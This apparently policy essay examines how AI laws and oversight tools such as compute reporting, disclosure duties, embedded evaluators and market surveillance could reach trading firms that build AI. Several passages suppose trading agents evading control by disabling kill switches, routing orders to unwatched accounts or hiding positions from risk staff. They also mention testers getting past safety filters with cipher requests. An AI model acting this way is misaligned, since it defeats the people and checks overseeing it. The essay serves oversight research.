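| Agents running on an AI laboratory's model | The laboratory is the developer, and the firm has no duties | The laboratory has the duties for the model | Whether the laboratory would hear of an incident |

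The drafting of both state laws makes the third case awkward. If an AI laboratory used 9×10^25 operations to train an open-weight model and the trading firm adds 2×10^25, the total is 1.1×10^26. Both laws count the original training run and later changes towards the threshold for a frontier model, so the new model might well be one. But they define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the trading firm used only a fifth of that.

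The better reading is that the firm is not a frontier developer. Otherwise, anyone who spent an hour fine-tuning a sufficiently large open-weight model would become one. A state could reply that the definition of a developer refers to a compute total that includes the original training run. DIGIT could clarify this for New York by writing a rule.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for the modification if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, this threshold would be about 1.1×10^24 operations, or roughly three days of computing at the Texas site. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The exception for internal use could still apply.

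On the fourth case, Davis Wright Tremaine states that companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law. The laboratory must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, which appears to include incidents at a customer. But it can report only what it knows, and the state laws do not require the trading firm to tell it anything.

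The American laws apply most clearly to training a huge general model from scratch, which a trading firm has the least commercial reason to do. They largely don't cover the cheaper options of further training an open-weight model or building agents on a rented one. According to SB 53's opening findings, models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

### Would a $2 billion trading loss be reportable?

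Suppose a firm's trading agents run out of control for an hour and lose $2 billion, but nobody is hurt. If the agents use a price-prediction model or a model from an AI laboratory, the firm has nothing to report under either state law. Assume instead that they use the firm's own general model, trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The loss is twice the $1 billion threshold for property damage, and both laws count intangible property, which probably includes money. But the model must also have done one of the things on the list of catastrophic risks, which does not include trading badly.

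The firm might have to report if the model "evaded" its control, but neither law defines the word. Knight Capital's staff could not work out how to stop their program for 45 minutes, but a malfunction like that probably doesn't count, because the program was not avoiding them. An agent would probably be evading control if it disabled the firm's kill function or moved its orders to an account that staff were not watching.

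If the agents had tricked other traders with false orders, without meaningful human oversight, a prosecutor might also compare that to theft "by false pretense". But the relevant loss would then be the other traders' loss, which would have to exceed $1 billion.

Even if the model did evade control, a trading firm's losses might not count as property damage, because both laws exclude "the loss of value of equity". This clearly covers a fall in the firm's own share price, and it may also cover a fall in the price of shares the firm has bought. Suppose the agents buy $10 billion of shares and the firm later sells them for $8 billion. The firm has $2 billion less in cash, but only because its shares lost value, so on the broader reading the loss would be excluded. The exclusion would not apply to the same loss on government bonds. If the agents lost $1.2 billion on shares and $800 million on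 bonds, only the bond loss would count on the broader reading, and it would fall short of the threshold. The legislatures were probably not thinking of trading firms when they wrote the exclusion, and neither law makes clear which reading is correct.

Deception could make even a $50,000 loss reportable, although a $2 billion loss from an honest mistake would not be. If the agents had hidden their positions from the risk team, the firm would have to consider whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

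The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, with no $1 billion threshold and no exclusion for shares. A firm whose general-purpose model fell under the Act's systemic-risk rules might therefore have to report the $2 billion loss to the EU, but not to New York or California. The firm would first have to accept that its trading was more than a purely internal process.

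## What could extend oversight to trading firms?

A trading firm decides for itself whether an AI law covers its model, and officials have no routine way to check. They could seek evidence from the companies that sell the firm computing power, require the firm to disclose more, or place evaluators inside it. Financial supervisors could also work with AI safety institutes or watch the market for unexplained profits.

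### Ask the sellers of computing power

Cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how many hours, for billing, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), but their confidentiality terms keep them from looking at what a customer is doing.

A cloud provider could learn little from bills alone about how a large trading firm uses its chips. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips as fast as an H100 at 40% utilisation. At the guessed price of $4 per chip-hour, Jane Street's reported contract with Crusoe would buy about 650 million chip-hours a year. Crusoe could not tell from that total whether the firm had trained nine models of that size or run 6,500 experiments of 100,000 chip-hours each.

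A provider could learn more from how the chips work together. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at regular intervals for weeks, while small experiments start and stop separately. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) outlines a method in which providers would record how known jobs behave on the hardware best suited to frontier training, then train a program to recognise similar jobs. Recognising jobs gets harder if the customer disguises its work. A trading firm has a strong financial reason to do so, although breaking up a training run to hide it would probably slow it down.

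The US Commerce Department proposed two rules in 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), the first would have made American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report transactions that could lead to the training of a large AI model. It would have applied to a British trading firm that rented American chips, but not to an American one. As of March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal.

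The second appeared in the Federal Register (2024) that September, and it put the duty on the developer or the owner of the chips. Every quarter, any American person or company would have had to notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if it had done either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- trained any AI model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquired a computing cluster with very fast internal connections and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second

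BIS would then have asked about the company's training plans, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, who held the model's weights, and how the company protected them. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and BIS would have kept the answers confidential.

BIS was mainly interested in general models that could threaten national security, but the proposed text covered "any AI model training run" above the threshold. It would therefore have included a huge price-prediction model, which the California and New York laws leave out. The cluster threshold was less useful. Jane Street's Texas site peaks at about 10^19 operations a second, a tenth of that threshold, yet it could train a model that takes 10^26 operations in under a year. The firm's planned data centres of 100 to 200 megawatts might well exceed the cluster threshold.

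The proposal carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A later order required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, according to the text on Counsel Stack. An online tracker's copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* shows no final rule, so the proposal seems to have lapsed.

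### Chips that the firm owns

Checks by cloud companies do not work when a firm has its own data centre, as Jane Street does in Texas and Hudson River Trading does in Norway. The chip manufacturer may know how many chips it sold and to whom, but not what the buyer does with them. The BIS proposal would have covered private clusters, but only if their owners reported them honestly.

Electricity use is harder to hide. A bill that Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer had in November 2026 would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The Texas site is probably too small, because 56 racks at about 120 kilowatts each would use roughly 7 megawatts. The bill would cover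 the larger sites that Jane Street has discussed. Officials would learn from the reports that a data centre existed, but not what its owner was training there.

Lifland (2026) goes further in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposing that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between uses such as AI research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the chips they could see were doing what the company claimed, and that the company had no other chips. Lifland wants these audits mainly so that AI laboratories can slow down and prove it to one another. The same audit could show whether a trading firm was using its chip-hours on one very large model.

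The closest precedent in trading is the Market Access Rule, which makes brokers check their customers' orders. Merrill Lynch set some of its limits so high that they were useless, and a cloud company with a $6 billion customer would be similarly tempted to check loosely. Reporting thresholds would therefore work better if the government set them. Officials would also need to add up a firm's computing use across all its suppliers and affiliates, as SEBI had to treat four Jane Street companies as one trader.

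Even perfect compute reports would miss the ways to get a powerful model that use the least compute. DeepSeek-V3's final training stage took 5,000 chip-hours, about 1/14,000 of what a 10^26-operation run would take, and an agent built on a rented model needs no training. Compute reporting can still identify the few organisations able to train a frontier model from scratch, with little work. BIS expected its rule to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

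### Require firms to disclose internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee a private AI system, but only oversight could force the company to provide it. Its example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025 that would let officials request a company's code, data and model weights. Officials would first have to know which company to ask, and a model with no outside users gives them no clue. A general duty to disclose would require companies to come forward without being asked.

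Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of the risks of internal deployment, defined the term broadly enough to cover a trading firm as well as a laboratory. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite Apollo's warnings that an internal model could exploit its access to model weights and training systems, and that a company's own staff could misuse the model. Apollo called for regular reports and outside oversight.

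Charnock and colleagues worked out what those reports should contain. They chose a different definition of internal deployment, which covers models that laboratories use for sensitive jobs such as AI research, generating training data and running core systems. A trading agent would not meet that definition, but many of their questions would apply to one with little change. The last column of the table lists suggested versions for a trading firm.

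| Subject | What Charnock and colleagues would ask a laboratory | A version for a trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? | Which bought or downloaded models does the firm use, and how has it changed them? |
| Use | How long do models work without human direction? | Can an agent change trading code or send orders before a person has looked? |
| Safeguards | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Has the firm tested this with agents that it rewards for simulated profit? |
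| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? | May an agent contact computers outside the firm? |

None of the trading firm's answers would reveal which shares the firm expected to rise.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), borrows from the reports that listed companies file with the SEC. A developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its AI research, and again within four business days of a major change. The reports would include figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of the developer's computing power that went to autonomous work. If a firm's agents made 10,000 changes to its research code in a day and employees reviewed 50 of them, its report would show a review rate of 0.5%.

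The blueprint counts internal use as deployment. It would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. Jane Street could easily afford to cross both thresholds, and the blueprint's definition does not exclude price-prediction models. But ARI had in mind a handful of well-resourced frontier developers. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups also urged the Senate to require independent audits and called for more examination of models before companies use them internally. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that ARI proposed a framework in October on how companies use AI to develop new models.

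The Senate staff found that a firm may not consider its systems AI even when they fit the legal definition, which is a reason not to rely on firms' own descriptions. A disclosure rule would be harder to avoid if it required firms to report what their software can do, for example whether any of it can write and run code without a person's approval. Timing is also a problem because, as Kwon and Casper noted, a company with no release dates to meet can change an internal model continuously. Trading firms often retrain their models, so a quarterly report could be out of date within days. ARI's four-day filings would help, as long as the firm recognised a change as major.

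Trading firms would object that the reports could expose their secrets. A rival might infer even from a sudden increase in the computing power used for research that the firm had found something. The firms have already defeated one attempt to let regulators see their source code without a subpoena. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality rules. That would reduce the risk of leaks but not remove it, since hackers have broken into the SEC's own filing system. A regulator could lower the risk further by reading the most sensitive records at the firm's offices, as the CFTC once proposed for source code.

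### Put evaluators inside the firm

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

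Evaluators working inside a company can find problems that no document would reveal. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. An evaluator at a trading firm could test whether a research agent can hide its activity from the risk team or escape its simulator.

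The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because the law requires banks to admit examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and negotiated the terms. The companies had reason to invite them, since customers, investors and governments want some assurance that the companies' models are safe, and a favourable report from an outsider is more convincing than the company's own.

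A firm with no customers for its models gains much less from this, because it would have to show outsiders some of its most valuable work in return for a good reputation it hardly needs. The Financial Times reported that Jane Street accepted higher borrowing costs to publish less.

A firm has one selfish reason to agree to outside testing. An agent that escapes its controls could lose the firm's money or leak its strategies, and outside testers may notice weaknesses that employees have missed. But the firm could instead hire a security company to look for the same weaknesses and keep the results private.

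Banks and AI laboratories could make evaluation a condition of doing business with trading firms. The banks that guarantee a firm's trades already demand information from it, and they would suffer if a runaway agent bankrupted the firm. An AI laboratory could require its biggest customers to accept tests of the agents they build on its models. Either might lose business to a competitor that asked for less, and a firm could avoid a laboratory's tests by using an open-weight model.

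A proprietary trading firm would probably admit evaluators only if a law required it. ARI's blueprint would require this of the developers it covers. At first, government staff would do all the examining, in a team modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Private evaluators could take over some of the work later, if enough good ones existed. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no evaluator could depend too heavily on one developer's fees. Examiners would have to report any imminent danger immediately. Officials could then halt a model's internal use for 72 hours, or longer if they asked a court for an extension within that time.

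A trading firm would worry that an evaluator might later take its secrets to a rival. Jane Street sued Millennium over this kind of loss. ARI would restrict evaluators from moving to the companies they examine, but a trading firm would also want to stop them from joining its competitors. Evaluators could avoid learning most of the firm's strategies by testing an agent on invented market data. They need to know whether the agent breaks out of its simulator, and they can test that even if its forecasts are poor.

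Inside access also achieves little if nobody acts on what the evaluators find. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority had criticised Citigroup's trading controls for years before the $444 billion order. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a critical report, but a trading firm with no customers would have less to fear from bad publicity. Evaluators there would need a regulator to act on their findings.

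### Combine legal access with technical skill

Financial supervisors can already demand information from trading firms, but their staff have little experience testing general models for dangerous abilities. AI safety institutes have that experience but generally need an invitation to test a company's models. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, non-public versions of filters that block harmful requests. The government testers found ways around the filters, such as writing requests in cipher, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

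A joint inspection could combine a financial regulator's legal powers with an AI safety institute's expertise. Suppose a European regulator learns that a firm's research agents write code for its trading programs. The regulator uses its power to request information about algorithmic trading and the systems behind it. Specialists from the institute prepare the tests, which might include telling the agents to break into a mock exchange. The firm runs the tests on its own computers while officials from both bodies watch. The regulator keeps the results, and the specialists never need a copy of the model.

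In the flash crash inquiry, the CFTC and the SEC needed each other's records to trace how the fall had spread, and combining the data took months. If agencies wait for an AI accident before arranging to work together, they will probably lose time in the same way.

A trading firm could argue that financial supervisors have no authority to investigate whether its model can help design a weapon. It might win, as the groups that challenged the SEC's dealer rule did. Supervisors would have a stronger case for testing the model's ability to hack, since an agent that could break into an exchange would be an obvious danger to markets. A test for knowledge of biological weapons would probably require a new law. Officials would also need permission to share a firm's confidential information with the institute.

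The Trump administration has considered creating an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal in July. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar body, funded by the industry, with a board of independent technical experts and help from government laboratories in designing tests. The report left open how the government would pay for the regulator, what the regulator would test and how large a role the SEC would have.

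An SEC responsible for both trading firms and AI testing could send qualified staff to examine a trading firm's model. However, the plan was largely a response to AI laboratories' complaints about officials delaying their releases. If the new body covered only companies that release models, it would leave out trading firms, many of which also stayed outside FINRA for years.

Membership is one of the design choices that matter here. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that such choices would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator worked. Steele (2026) argued from the history of finance, in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, that industry bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. ARI would likewise leave standards and penalties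 to the government.

The SEC has also been asking firms about AI directly. It scheduled a discussion for 9 November 2026 on how market participants use "super intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI. *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026) lists the topics as the technology's uses, risks and costs, and how the SEC could support it. Such discussions can help supervisors learn what to ask, but firms choose what they share.

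### Watch the market for unusual profits

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, thinks superhuman AI would make money most easily in financial markets. Nikulina reports in *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes* that he thinks whoever built artificial general intelligence would probably keep it secret for as long as possible and trade with it. If so, the traders who lost money to it might be the first outsiders to notice.

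A market maker can notice when somebody is trading with better forecasts. Suppose it sells thousands of shares at $10.01, and the price normally rises about as often as it falls in the minute after a sale. If that changes and the price rises after 60% of its sales, somebody with better forecasts is probably buying. The market maker might not know who, because trading on an exchange is mostly anonymous, but a regulator with account-level records could find out which accounts kept buying just before prices rose.

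That would identify a successful trader, but success has many causes. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more than other funds, after adjusting for risk. These funds used tools like ChatGPT, which anyone can buy. A firm can also profit from a faster connection, a volatile market, inside information or luck. Jane Street's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 got a large boost from its stake in Anthropic, which had nothing to do with its trading models.

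A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading profits can be. Suppose that in any year one trading firm in 1,000 secretly has a superhuman AI, and that such a firm has a 90% chance of extraordinary profits. Suppose 5% of the other firms also make extraordinary profits for ordinary reasons. For a firm with extraordinary profits, the chance that it has a superhuman AI is:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%

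An investigator would find an ordinary explanation about 98 times out of 100.

Losses are no easier to interpret. In summer 2025, hedge funds that bet on some shares and against others lost an estimated 4% in less than two months, while the broad market rose 8%. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* presents the episode as a case of crowding, in which many funds hold similar positions, though a trader might have suspected a brilliant new competitor. The commentary also cites finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira's finding that trading agents built on similar language models respond to the same signals in similar ways. Widespread losses could therefore come from many firms using the same well-known model.

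The owner of a superhuman AI could also avoid attention by spreading its trades over many markets and accepting smaller profits. Large orders move prices against the buyer, so it would have a reason to trade cautiously anyway.

DeepSeek is the strongest evidence against relying on profits to find firms building advanced AI. High-Flyer launched it after losing money, so anyone watching for unusual profits would have looked at other funds.

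Supervisors can still reasonably use profits to decide where to look first, as SEBI did with Jane Street's trades. They could give priority to a firm that combined unexplained profits with a very large computing cluster and a team of language model researchers. That combination would justify asking the firm questions but not accusing it of wrongdoing.

### The case against special rules

Governments might reasonably take no action specific to trading firms. Few of these firms are likely to train a general model, because renting or downloading one costs much less. If one did train a model using more than 10^26 operations, the existing state laws would probably apply. Supervisors have limited staff, and looking for hidden general AI at market makers would take time away from overseeing AI laboratories, where the most capable known models are.

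New duties would also create risks. Each extra copy of a secret gives thieves another chance to steal it, and a government database of trading firms' AI plans would be an attractive target. A badly designed rule might also push firms into less visible arrangements, such as moving their research to a country that doesn't require them to disclose it.

Organisations other than trading firms could also develop AI in private. Kwon and Casper give the example of a social media company that uses a powerful internal model to analyse its users' behaviour. A drug company, a military contractor or a billionaire could also buy the chips and publish nothing. A law written for trading firms would cover none of them, and a trading group might avoid it by moving its AI research into a separate company that did not trade.

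These are good reasons to base any new duty on what an organisation builds and how it uses it, whatever its industry. They are weaker reasons to exempt trading firms from such a duty or never to check on them. Even when a rule covers every industry, officials can overlook some of them. BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and described all of them as technology companies. That was probably right at the time, because even XTX's 20,000 GPUs, if they were as fast as H100s, would have reached only a fifth of the computing power set by the cluster threshold. Two years later, officials who searched only among technology companies could miss Jane Street.
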